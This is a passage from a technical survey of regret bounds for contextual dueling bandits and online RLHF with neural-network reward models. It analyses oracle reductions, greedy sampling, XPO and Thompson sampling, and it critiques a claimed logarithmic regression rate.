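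### The reduction for votes

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, extend the reduction to comparisons. Their oracle takes a pair of options and predicts the probability that the first one wins. The function class models these probabilities directly, and they don't have to come from scores for the individual options, so preferences may be cyclic.

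Without a score, the learner needs another standard to measure regret against. *Best-response regret* asks how well the best single option would do against the options the learner shows. If the learner draws both options from a distribution $p$, the regret of the round is, up to scaling,

$$\max_i\ \mathbb E_{x\sim p}\Big[P(i\text{ beats }x)-\tfrac12\Big].$$

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A learner that always shows A has a regret of 0.2 per round, because C would beat A 70% of the time. A learner that picks all three equally often has no regret, since every option wins half of its comparisons with that mixture. The best response may change in every round, so best-response regret is a stricter standard than comparison with one fixed policy. Under Bradley–Terry, the best response is always the option with the highest score, so best-response regret equals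 average regret measured in votes.

The regret is of order $\sqrt{KTR}$, as for numerical rewards. A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Write $q(x,x')$ for the predicted chance that $x$ beats $x'$, minus one half. The learner finds a distribution $p$ such that, for every option $x$,

$$\sum_{x'}p(x')\,q(x,x')+\frac{1}{\gamma\,p(x)}=\frac K\gamma,$$

and draws both options from it independently. Such a $p$ always exists if swapping the two options flips the sign of $q$. An option that would do well against the learner's mixture gets a high probability. With correct predictions for A, B and C and $\gamma=50$, the probabilities are about 76%, 16% and 8%. The learner therefore compares A with itself in 58% of rounds.

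If the predictions are right, the equation limits the regret of the round to $K/\gamma$. If option $i$ would do better against the mixture than the oracle predicts, by $u$ on average, then

$$u\le\frac{1}{\gamma p(i)}+\frac{\gamma\,p(i)\,u^2}{4}.$$

The equation for $p$ already includes the first term. The second term is at most $\gamma/4$ times the oracle's expected squared error, because the learner shows option $i$ first with probability $p(i)$. The total over all rounds is therefore at most $KT/\gamma+\gamma R/4$ in expectation, which equals $\sqrt{KTR}$ for the best $\gamma$.

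This bound has no factor of $1/\kappa$, because the oracle only has to predict votes. Where the sigmoid is flat, a large error in the scores barely changes the predicted votes and so does little harm. Converting the regret back into scores costs much less than $1/\kappa$, too. Above zero, the sigmoid rises steeply and then levels off, so if scores can differ by at most $D$, an option that trails the best by $u$ loses to it by a margin of at least

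$$\frac{\sigma(D)-1/2}{D}\,u .$$

For $D=2$, regret in scores is therefore at most 5.3 times regret in votes. For $D=10$ the factor is 20, whereas $1/\kappa$ is about 22,000.

### Regression rates for networks

The regret bound now depends on how small $R$ can be. For a linear score with $d$ features and numerical rewards, an efficient oracle achieves $R$ of order $d\log(T/d)$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{dKT}$ up to logarithms. If $d$ is the parameter count of a network, the bound is trivial when $d$ exceeds $T$, as it is with the elliptical potential lemma.

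Online gradient descent changes the weights slightly after every observation. If the weights have bounded length, its regression regret is of order $\sqrt T$, with no dependence on $d$, and SquareCB's regret is then of order $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$. Foster and Rakhlin point out that the same bound holds for any kernel if the true score has a bounded norm, so it also covers the neural tangent kernel of a very wide network.

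When the norm is bounded, this rate is better than most of the earlier ones. For 10 features, the worst-case bound grows like $T^{0.75}$ here, compared with $T^{1.4}$ for NeuralUCB and $T^{0.95}$ for its staged version. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds here and about a million times as many for the staged version. However, the staged version's bound depends much less strongly on $K$.

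Votes don't change the rate. Foster and Rakhlin use an algorithm called GLMtron for rewards whose mean is a known link applied to a linear score, and it works for comparisons if the input is a feature difference $z$. After each vote $y$, it moves the weights by

$$\eta\,\big(y-\sigma(\theta^\top z)\big)\,z .$$

If the prediction differs from the true winning chance by $e$, the squared distance to the true weights shrinks on average by at least $8\eta e^2-\eta^2c^2$, where $c$ is the maximum length of $z$. The distance can't become negative, so for a suitable step size $\eta$ the expected total squared error is at most $\tfrac14c\|f\|\sqrt T$. Inserting this into the bound for votes gives an expected regret, measured in votes, of at most

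$$\tfrac12\sqrt{K\,c\,\|f\|}\;T^{3/4}.$$

Regret in votes is at most 1/2 per round, so for five options, a norm of 5 and $c=2$, this bound falls below the trivial bound of $T/2$ after 2,500 rounds. The bound of Verma and colleagues can grow faster than $T$ for the same kernel. The first bound, however, holds only for the fixed kernel. A finite network adds a linearisation error, and the argument does not cover a network that learns its features.

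Foster and Rakhlin also consider networks that can learn features. They measure a class by its *entropy*, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within $\varepsilon$ on any sample. If the entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$, the best possible regret grows like

$$T^{\frac{1+p}{2+p}} .$$

For deep networks whose layers have suitably bounded norms, $p=2$, so the rate is again $T^{3/4}$. The upper bound assumes random contexts and a separate network for each option. The matching lower bound holds for a slightly modified class with the same entropy.

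The oracle behind this result is impractical. It averages the predictions of all the approximating functions, giving less weight to those with larger past errors. For $T=10{,}000$, the appropriate precision is about $T^{-1/4}=0.1$. The entropy is then about 100, ignoring constants, so the oracle must track about $e^{100}$, or $10^{43}$, functions.

### A claim of logarithmic regression regret

Deb and colleagues aim for a faster rate with an oracle that can be run in practice. They start from an earlier result that online gradient descent on a wide network has regression regret of order $\sqrt T$, which yields bandit regret of order $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$. They claim regression regret of order $\log T$, which would reduce the bandit regret to $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on the effective dimension.

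For five options and 10,000 rounds, the two rates are about 2,236 and 224, ignoring constants. The constants in SquareCB's theorem narrow the difference. With $\delta=0.05$, the regret bound is about 12,400 for $R=\sqrt T$, which is above the trivial bound of 10,000, and about 6,150 for $R=\ln T$.

Gradient descent has logarithmic regret when each round's loss curves upwards in every direction of weight space. A network's loss on one observation doesn't, because many different weights fit that observation equally well. Deb and colleagues therefore add a small random term to the network's output:

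$$\tilde h(x)=h(x;\theta)+\frac{c_p}{m^{1/4}}\sum_j\epsilon_j(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j}),$$

where $c_p$ is a constant and each $\epsilon_j$ is 1 or −1 at random. They average the loss over $S$ independent draws of these signs, where $S$ is of order $\log m$. They argue that this loss has a single minimum in each round and grows quadratically around it, and their general theorem then bounds the regression regret by

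$$O(\log T)+\epsilon T+2\min_\theta\sum_t\ell_t(\theta).$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the loss is from convex, and it vanishes as the network gets wider. The last term is twice the total loss of the best fixed weights. Deb and colleagues show that this term is small using the fact that a very wide network can fit any $T$ observations exactly. They allow the weights in each layer to move a distance of order $\sqrt T/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix. The proof requires a width of order $T^5$.

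### Why the claim fails

The last step of the proof concludes that the learner's own total squared loss is of order $\log T$. This can't be true if the outcomes are noisy. Suppose each outcome is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The learner has to predict before it sees the outcome, so even a perfect prediction of 0.7 has an expected squared error of

$$0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21 .$$

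The paper's loss includes a factor of 1/2, so the expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 1,050, while $\ln T$ is 9.2. A hidden constant can't make up the difference, because the factor needed grows with the number of rounds, from at least 114 for 10,000 rounds to at least 7,600 for a million.

The best weights in hindsight don't have this problem, because they are chosen after all the outcomes are known and can fit the noise. This is why the regression regret is linear in $T$. If we compare the learner only with networks too simple to fit the noise, the last term of the general theorem is about $0.21T$, so the bound is still linear.

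A separate problem is that the perturbed loss in a given round has no unique minimum. For a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, $S$ is 56, and the loss depends on over a million weights only through the network's output and 56 random sums. Changing the weights in a way that preserves these 57 numbers doesn't change the loss. The proof establishes the curvature with high probability for each fixed direction, but not for all directions at once.

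The theorem fails even without noise, because its conditions allow any true score function as long as no two inputs coincide. That includes the coin-flip scores on which every algorithm has expected regret of $T/4$. With two options and 10,000 rounds, this regret is 2,500, while $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 141. The version that Deb and colleagues published at ICLR 2024 has the same theorems and the same argument about fitting the outcomes.

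Deb and colleagues give a second algorithm, NeuFastCB, which uses the KL loss (the logistic loss, up to a term that doesn't depend on the prediction). They claim regret of order $\sqrt{KL^*}+K$, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best policy, which would be small when the best option rarely fails. But their regression theorem for this loss requires every outcome to lie between $z$ and $1-z$ for some $z>0$. A vote is always 0 or 1, so the theorem doesn't cover comparisons. The restriction matters because a sigmoid reaches 0 or 1 only if the score is infinite, so a network with bounded outputs can't fit a vote exactly. The bandit theorem relies on this result but doesn't restate the condition.

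NeuFastCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB, neural Thompson sampling and two other neural methods in experiments on six classification datasets. To make the problem harder, Deb and colleagues showed the learner more examples from whichever class it had recently got wrong most often. An option earned a reward of 1 if it was the correct class and 0 otherwise, with no added noise. The main comparison also left out the random perturbation and used ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, while the theorem assumes smooth activations. The results support inverse gap weighting with an ordinary network, but they don't test the claimed rate.

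The older rate of $T^{3/4}$ doesn't require the learner to predict noise. Gradient descent's regret is proportional to $\sqrt T$ times the distance between the starting weights and the weights it competes with. If a set of weights within a fixed distance of the start represents the true score, which is the bounded-norm condition, the learner can compete with those weights and ignore the ones that fit the noise. If the distance can grow like $\sqrt T$, as in the proof by Deb and colleagues, the regression regret from this argument is linear in $T$.

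### Which networks an oracle can learn

We can ask whether any oracle exists for a class of networks without asking how to compute it. The standard tool is *sequential Rademacher complexity*, which Dong and colleagues used to analyse ViOlin. For random signs $\epsilon_t$, each 1 or −1, it is

$$\sup_{\mathbf x}\ \mathbb E\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{t=1}^T\epsilon_t\,f\big(\mathbf x_t(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_{t-1})\big).$$

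An adversary chooses each input $\mathbf x_t$ after seeing the earlier signs. If the complexity grows more slowly than $T$, some online predictor has sublinear regression regret. The usual proof treats prediction as a game and shows that a good strategy exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to compute one.

Step functions show why it matters whether the inputs are fixed before the signs are drawn. Each step function on the interval from 0 to 1 is 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. On $T$ fixed inputs, these functions can produce only $T+1$ patterns, so they match random signs poorly. But an adversary who sees each sign before choosing the next input can run a binary search, placing each input at the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still be. Some threshold then fits every sign, and the complexity is $T/2$.

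Two ReLU neurons are enough to approximate a step:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(k(x-c)+1\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(k(x-c)\big)$$

rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $1/k$. Without a limit on $k$, the binary search can go on forever. With a limit, it ends after about $\log_2k$ steps. Bounds on the weights therefore matter more for online prediction than the number of neurons does. This fits the polynomial bound that Dong and colleagues proved for two-layer networks.

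*Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) finds a similar divide when the learner sees the exact output after each prediction, which reveals much more than a single vote. Several kinds of one-layer networks are learnable, but with two or more layers no learner can guarantee a finite total error, even with only a few neurons. In one of the learnable cases, the neuron has an invertible activation such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero. Each output then reveals the weighted sum inside the neuron, so the learner can only be wrong when a new input is linearly independent of the earlier ones. This happens at most about as many times as there are features.

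A margin condition makes deeper networks learnable. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, study networks in which every neuron sorts its inputs into two classes. If every neuron does so with a margin of at least $\gamma$ on every input that comes up, some learner makes at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{\log|\mathcal Y|}{\gamma^{4L+2}}\Big)$$

mistakes, where $L$ is the depth and $\mathcal Y$ is the set of possible labels. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features or neurons. For a margin of 0.1, though, the factor $1/\gamma^{4L+2}$ is $10^{10}$ at depth 2 and $10^{14}$ at depth 3. The known lower bound is only of order $1/\gamma^2$, or 100, when there are at least that many features, and whether the bound has to grow exponentially with depth is an open question. The result also assumes that a network in the class produces every label without noise.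 If the favourite wins only 70% of votes, any learner mispredicts at least 30% of them, so no finite mistake bound is possible.

### Who supplies the oracle

Even when a good predictor exists, computing it may take too long. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit can classify a set of points correctly. So, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm solves every such problem. This is a worst-case result, so gradient descent may still work on the data people actually have, but a theorem can't simply assume that every small network can be fitted exactly and efficiently. Very wide networks avoid the problem because gradient descent can fit almost any data with them, but the oracle then needs a norm bound to keep it from fitting the noise.

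Earlier reductions relied on classification problems that are intractable even for simple classes. Foster and Rakhlin chose regression partly because it is easier. For a linear score, least squares has an explicit solution. For a deep network, a developer would use ordinary gradient training as the oracle, and $R$ has no proven value outside the wide-network setting.

The oracle's task is easier if users' questions are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Deb and colleagues note that Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) obtained optimal regret in this case with only about $\log T$ calls to an *offline* oracle, which fits a fixed batch of data. A learner could, for example, retrain each time the number of rounds doubles, or about 13 times in 10,000 rounds. This is much closer to how developers train networks, and the oracle has to generalise from each batch to new questions instead of predicting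 well on every possible sequence. The reduction still assumes that the oracle finds a good fit.

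## Online RLHF with general classes of reward models

The oracle reductions leave open how well a network predicts votes. In another group of theorems, written with RLHF in mind, the learner fits the votes by *maximum likelihood*, minimising the logistic loss over a class of score functions. The class can be anything, including all networks of a given architecture, so these theorems formally cover deep reward models. However, every bound contains some measure of the class, which can be enormous for a network. Most of the theorems also use a different definition of regret, which is how several of them obtain regret that grows as $\log T$.

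### Regret with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

RLHF trains a *policy* $\pi$, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Developers don't usually want the highest learned score at any price, because a policy that moves far from its starting point can exploit errors in the learned score. They therefore penalise the policy's distance from a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, usually the language model as it was before training on preferences. For a single question, the *KL-regularised objective* is

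$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\Big[f(x)-\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\Big],$$

and the full objective averages this over questions. The expected log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. A small $\eta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and a large $\eta$ lets it chase the score. The best policy has a simple form,

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{\eta f(x)},$$

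and it is random. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, and their scores are 1, 0.6 and 0 as before, the best policies are as follows.

| $\eta$ | A | B | C | Average score lost against always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 33% | 18% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% | 0.007 |

KL-regularised regret is the total shortfall in $J$. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that for policies of this exponential form, the shortfall in a round equals $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, so it is zero only if the learner matches every probability in $\pi^*$. For $\eta=1$, a learner that always shows A loses no score, but its KL-regularised regret is 0.71 per round. A learner that follows $\pi^*$ has no KL-regularised regret but loses 0.31 of score per round. KL-regularised regret can therefore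 grow logarithmically while ordinary regret grows linearly.

### Greedy sampling

The simplest algorithm comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner draws one answer from its current policy and a second from the reference policy.
2. The user votes.
3. The learner fits a score function $\hat f$ to all past votes by maximum likelihood.
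4. The new policy is proportional to $\pi_0(x)e^{\eta\hat f(x)}$.

"Greedy" means that the learner uses $\hat f$ as it is, with no bonus for uncertainty, although its answers are still random. Only the first answer counts towards the regret. If the reference policy picks A, B and C equally often, the second answer falls short of A by 0.47 on average, so counting it would add 0.23 to the average regret in every round.

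The theorem assumes a class $\mathcal F$ of $N$ functions with scores between 0 and 1, one of which is the true score. It measures the uncertainty of a pair by how much two functions in the class can disagree about it, relative to their disagreement on past pairs:

$$U_t(x,x')=\sup_{g,h\in\mathcal F}\frac{|\Delta(x,x')|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{s<t}\Delta(x_s,x'_s)^2}},\qquad \Delta(x,x')=\big(g(x)-g(x')\big)-\big(h(x)-h(x')\big).$$

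For linear scores this is essentially the relative width. Adding up $\min\{1,U_t^2\}$ over $T$ rounds, for the worst possible sequence of pairs, gives a version of the eluder dimension, here written $E_T$. With $d$ features it is of order $d\log T$, by the elliptical potential lemma. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Wu and colleagues bound the regret by order

$$e^{\eta}\,E_T\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

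In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) trace the constants through the proof and find a factor of $\eta e^{2\eta}$ instead of $e^\eta$.

Greedy learners failed in the earlier examples because they could stop trying an option after one unlucky result. That can't happen here, because with scores between 0 and 1, every policy the learner can form gives each answer between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. For $\eta=1$ and three answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, no answer's probability falls below 12%.

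The regret is logarithmic because $J$ is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small error in the scores barely lowers it. The loss in a round is at most $\eta$ times the expected squared error of $\hat f$, so an error of 0.1 leads to a loss of at most $0.01\eta$. Estimation errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, so their squares shrink like $1/t$ and add up to order $\log T$. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which adds up to order $\sqrt T$.

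Wang and colleagues then remove the eluder dimension from the bound for the same algorithm. Any two policies of this form differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$ in the probability of any answer, so a fitted score that was accurate on past answers must also be accurate on the answers that the next policy will produce. In the version with numerical rewards, the total expected squared error over past rounds is at most $72\ln(2NT^3/\delta)$. The expected squared error in round $t$ is then at most

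$$\frac{72\,e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\,\ln\frac{2NT^3}{\delta},$$

and summing over rounds gives regret of order $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T\,\log(NT/\delta)$. The order is the same for votes.

### Putting a network into the bound

A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so $N$ has to become a *covering number*, whose logarithm is the entropy that Foster and Rakhlin use. The crude way to count is to round each weight. Seven billion weights between 0 and 1, at a resolution of 0.001, give $1000^{7\times10^9}$ networks, so

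$$\log N\approx7\times10^9\times6.9\approx5\times10^{10}.$$

Small changes to all the weights can add up across layers, so a resolution of 0.001 in the weights doesn't guarantee 0.001 in the score. However, refining the grid from 0.001 to $10^{-12}$ makes $\log N$ only four times as large.

For $\eta=1$, the KL-regularised regret of a greedy learner is at most $T$. With the constants from the proof for numerical rewards and $\log N=5\times10^{10}$, the bound of Wang and colleagues falls below $T$ only after about $10^{15}$ rounds.

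Bounding the entropy using norms instead of the number of parameters could help. With suitably bounded norms, the entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which is only a million at $\varepsilon=0.001$, ignoring constants that depend on the norms. But the regret would then probably no longer be logarithmic, because the learner has to balance a rounding error of $\varepsilon^2$ against an estimation error of $\varepsilon^{-2}/t$. The resulting squared error is about $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt T$.

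The eluder dimension is a more serious problem because it is exponential in the number of features even for a single ReLU neuron with a bias. For the class of neurons with a hidden cap in 50 dimensions, with $\lambda=1$, $E_T$ equals $T$ for any practical number of rounds. The original bound for greedy sampling then exceeds the trivial bound, while the bound of Wang and colleagues is unaffected.

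The remaining factor is exponential in $\eta$ and does not depend on the network's size. For scores between $-B$ and $B$, Kang bounds the ratio of the learner's policy to the reference policy by $e^{2\eta B}$. With $\eta=10$ and $B=1$, this bound is about $5\times10^8$. The factor $e^{2\eta}$ in the greedy bound has the same value, so with seven billion weights the product of the two factors is already over $10^{19}$.

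### When the reference policy rarely gives good answers

When good answers are common, the reference policy can plausibly provide the exploration. A pretrained language model often gives some good answers, so the learner only has to identify which of its answers people like.

Suppose instead that one answer scores 1 and all others score 0, and the reference policy gives the good answer with probability 1/10,000. For $\eta=10$, the best policy gives it 69% of the time. Votes between other answers reveal nothing about it, so unless the fitted reward model happens to favour it, the learner first shows it after about 5,000 rounds. Each of those rounds adds about 0.12 to the regularised regret, for a total of about 580.

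If the good answer is much rarer, the regret falls again. At a probability of $10^{-12}$, the best policy gives the good answer only about twice in 100 million rounds, so a learner that never finds it has almost no KL-regularised regret. The worst case is in between, at a probability of about $e^{-\eta}$, where the learner waits roughly $e^\eta/2$ rounds for an answer that the best policy gives half the time. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factor is necessary. This example suggests that a greedy learner can't avoid some exponential factor, although it doesn't show that the factor must be as large as $e^{2\eta}$.

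The hidden cap is an extreme case. With a uniform reference policy on the sphere and $\eta=10$, the best policy gives the cap a probability of at most $3\times10^{-15}$. A learner that shows random points therefore has almost no KL-regularised regret, even though it loses a full point of score in every round. This is why a bound without an eluder dimension doesn't contradict the result that no algorithm can find the cap. The best policy would favour the cap only if $\eta$ were above about 43, where $e^{2\eta}$ exceeds $10^{37}$.

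The greedy bound also implies a bound on ordinary regret. If the reference policy gives the best answer to every question with probability at least $p$, the first answer's loss in score in each round is at most that round's regularised regret plus $\ln(1/p)/\eta$. For the second term to approach zero, $\eta$ must grow with $T$, but it can grow only like $\log T$ before $e^{2\eta}$ exceeds $T$. The resulting bound on ordinary regret is of order $T/\log T$, which is sublinear, but halving the average regret requires squaring the number of rounds.

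Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a formal version of the rare-answer problem for online *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO skips the separate score function and trains the policy itself on the votes, with $\beta\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ as the implied score and $\beta=1/\eta$. With only two answers and $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in its first

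$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds falls short of the best $J$ by at least 1/8. For $\beta=0.01$ that is about 134,000 rounds, and for $\beta=0.005$ it is 36 billion. A learner that deliberately tried the neglected answer would find out about it almost at once.

### Exploration bonuses

A bonus for uncertainty removes the exponential factor in $\eta$. In the first algorithm of *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the learner adds a multiple of $U_t$ to each fitted score before it forms the policy, and compares an answer from the new policy with one from the previous policy. The theorem covers many penalties, and its constant for the penalty's shape is 1 for the KL divergence used here. The table omits constants and a shared factor of $\log(NT/\delta)$. The last column applies each bound to the hidden-cap class with $\eta=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, where regularised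 regret can't exceed 20,000.

| Method | Regularised regret | Hidden-cap class |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, original analysis | $\eta e^{2\eta}E_T$ | $5\times10^{13}$ |
| Greedy, without eluder dimension | $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T$ | $4\times10^{10}$ |
| With exploration bonus | $\eta E_T$ | $10^5$ |

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound of order $\sqrt{E_TT}$, up to logarithms, for methods with a bonus. It doesn't depend on $\eta$ and is the tighter bound when the penalty is very weak. They compared greedy sampling with a bonus method on a toy problem with numerical rewards, three questions, three answers and five candidate functions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate $\eta$, but the bonus method did better when $\eta$ was large.

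For a neural network, the bonus can therefore replace one exponential factor with another. It is also hard to compute, because $U_t$ depends on the largest disagreement between two networks.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* introduced a way to put the bonus inside DPO without computing any error bars. Its algorithm, XPO, draws one answer from the current policy and another, $\tilde x_s$, from the reference policy. It then picks the policy that minimises

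$$\alpha\sum_s\log\pi(\tilde x_s)\;-\;\sum_s\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w_s)}{\pi_0(w_s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l_s)}{\pi_0(l_s)}\Big),$$

where $w_s$ and $l_s$ are the winner and loser of round $s$. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first makes it costly to give high probability to answers that the reference policy already produces, so the policy shifts probability to other answers unless the votes count against them.

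The guarantee depends on the *coverability* of the policy class $\Pi$,

$$C=\min_\mu\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x}\frac{\pi(x)}{\mu(x)},$$

where $\mu$ can be any distribution over answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) contrasts this best-case coverage with the possibly poor coverage of a fixed reference policy. With two answers, a uniform $\mu$ gives $C\le2$ however rarely the reference policy produces one of them, so XPO escapes the exponential wait. With $K$ candidate answers, $C$ is at most $K$. For free-form text it can be far larger. If the class can make any one of $M$ answers nearly certain, then $C$ is close to $M$, because $\mu$ must give at least one of them a probability of $1/M$ or less.

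If the class contains the best regularised policy, and $\beta|\log(\pi/\pi_0)|$ never exceeds $V$, then after $T$ rounds the best policy found so far falls short by at most order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}}\,\log T,$$

where $R$ is the range of the scores. There is no eluder dimension in this bound, so for a short list of candidates a network enters only through the size of the class. That is still a lot. With five candidates, $V=R=1$ and $\log|\Pi|=5\times10^{10}$, the bound falls below 1 only after about $5\times10^{13}$ comparisons, even without the factor $\log T$ and the constants.

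In a preliminary experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched other versions of DPO with much less preference data. However, the theorem assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the training objective, and the bonus makes that objective non-convex even for policies whose implied scores are linear.

### Lopsided votes

The factor $e^{2R}$ in XPO's guarantee, which is about $5\times10^8$ for $R=10$, comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, not from the penalty. The greedy bounds don't show it because they fix the range of scores at 1, which means that no answer beats another more than 73% of the time. People often prefer a good answer to a bad one much more consistently than that.

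Comparing every new answer with a weak reference policy makes the problem worse. Suppose the reference answer scores 0 and two candidates score 9 and 10. The candidates beat the reference 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, so telling them apart takes on the order of 100,000 votes. If they are compared with each other instead, the better one wins 73% of votes, and a few dozen votes are enough to tell which is better.

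*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) reports that all earlier sample-size bounds for this family of algorithms were exponential in the score range, which researchers had conjectured was unavoidable. The paper attributes this dependence to the algorithms themselves, not merely to weak proofs, and presents SE-POPO as the first algorithm to avoid it. This fits with the dueling-bandit results of Ben Yahmed and colleagues and of Saha and Krishnamurthy, whose regret bounds have no factor of $1/\kappa$ in the main term. Even without that factor, bounds for neural networks still depend on the size of the model class and the amount of exploration required.

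### Thompson sampling

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, work with the ordinary score and no KL penalty. Their setting allows tasks of $H$ steps, such as a conversation, in which the user compares two whole attempts. In each round the learner chooses a policy by Thompson sampling and compares the result with an attempt by the previous round's policy. The regret counts both attempts and is of order

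$$H\,\kappa'\sqrt{D\,T\,\log(H\mathcal N/\delta)},$$

where $\kappa'$ is the inverse of the link slope and $\mathcal N$ is a type of covering number. $D$ is the *Bellman eluder dimension*, which applies the idea of the eluder dimension to errors in predicting the total future score. Feng and Fu put $\kappa'$ at 2 for the sigmoid. This can't be right, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. The inverse is at least 4 everywhere, and 5.1 for a one-step task with scores between 0 and 1.

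The theorem assumes that the learner knows the prior distribution from which the true function was drawn, and it bounds regret averaged over that prior. Its $D$ and $\mathcal N$ are those of a larger class than the original. Averaging score functions over a posterior (the updated distribution that the learner draws from) can produce a function outside the original class, so Feng and Fu "complete" the class by adding every such average. Completing a linear class changes nothing, since an average of linear functions is linear. But an average of several networks is generally a wider network, so the completed class is richer than the one the developer chose.

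Completion can make even a small class large, because after $T$ rounds there are up to $2^T$ possible vote histories, each with its own posterior. The logarithm of the completed class's size can therefore grow in proportion to $T$. Feng and Fu acknowledge that a finite class may have linear regret as a result, and they leave open which other classes stay tractable. Completion also can't shrink the eluder dimension, so the single ReLU neuron with a bias is a problem here too.

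### Bounded regret for the top-ranked answer

Kang argues that logarithmic regret understates how fast greedy methods learn, because KL-regularised regret keeps accumulating from small errors in the probabilities of inferior answers. *Temperature-zero regret* is instead the gap between the best true score and the true score of the answer with the highest fitted score. Kang proves that the total stays below a constant however long the learner runs. The algorithm is almost the same as Wu and colleagues', but it draws both answers from the current policy.

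The answers shown are still random, so this does not bound the regret that users experience. With $\eta=1$ in the example with A, B and C, the learner would soon rank A first but would still show it only about half of the time.

The theorem has these conditions:

- The true score function belongs to the class, and the learner finds the exact best fit in every round.
- The class is compact, meaning that it contains its limits and that, for any accuracy, finitely many of its functions approximate all the others. Each score must also vary continuously with the answer.
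- Under every function in the class, and for almost every question, there is a single best answer among those the reference policy can give, and it leads all the others by at least a fixed margin.

Under these conditions, the expected loss of every function that picks wrong answers exceeds that of the true function by at least a fixed amount $\gamma$. The probability that such a function fits $t$ votes better than the true one then falls exponentially in $t$, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

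Kang notes that networks with bounded weights and continuous activations can satisfy the compactness condition. The margin condition is harder to satisfy because it rules out ties for the best answer. Suppose one network in the class ranks A first for some question and another ranks B first. If we gradually change the first network's weights into the second's, the top answer has to change at some point, and there two answers tie. A class with continuously adjustable weights can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its networks already rank the same answers first, which leaves nothing to learn. Restricting the weights to a finite grid avoids this argument, but the class must still exclude every network that produces a tie, such as the one with all weights zero.

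The constant can also be extremely large. For comparisons between two answers, $\gamma$ contains a factor of $e^{-4\eta B}$, and the bound is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. With $\eta=10$ and $B=1$, the bound is more than $10^{37}$ times the product of the logarithm of the covering number and the largest possible loss in a round. With $\eta=1$, the factor is still over a million.

Kang's experiment used six answers and a score with 25 parameters, and temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100 for $\eta$ of 1, 2 and 3. Kang searched for a problem in which the best answer always led by at least 0.2 and tried 47 candidates before finding one. Kang notes that the fitted class violated the margin condition because it contained the all-zero score. The fast learning in this experiment therefore doesn't depend on that condition, and the theorem doesn't explain it.

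### What exact training means in these proofs

All of these methods assume that the computation in each round is done exactly. The greedy methods need a maximum-likelihood fit over the whole class, XPO needs the minimum of a non-convex objective, and Thompson sampling needs an exact draw from a posterior over networks. Feng and Fu's proof also uses the posterior draw in place of the maximum-likelihood estimate.

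In their proof for the greedy method, Wu and colleagues use maximum likelihood only to show that the fitted function fits the votes at least as well as the true one. Training therefore doesn't have to reach the global optimum. A large network that fits nearly every vote would meet this requirement, but its size also increases $\log N$.

If the trained function's log-likelihood falls short of the true function's, the shortfall adds directly to the bound on the total squared error. A fixed shortfall per vote makes the regret bound linear in $T$. For a shortfall of 0.001 per vote, the factor $e^{2\eta}$ multiplies this to about 0.007 per round for $\eta=1$ and about 485,000 for $\eta=10$, before other constants. Kang's argument holds only if the shortfall is smaller than $\gamma$, which for $\eta=10$ and $B=1$ is less than $10^{-17}$ per vote.

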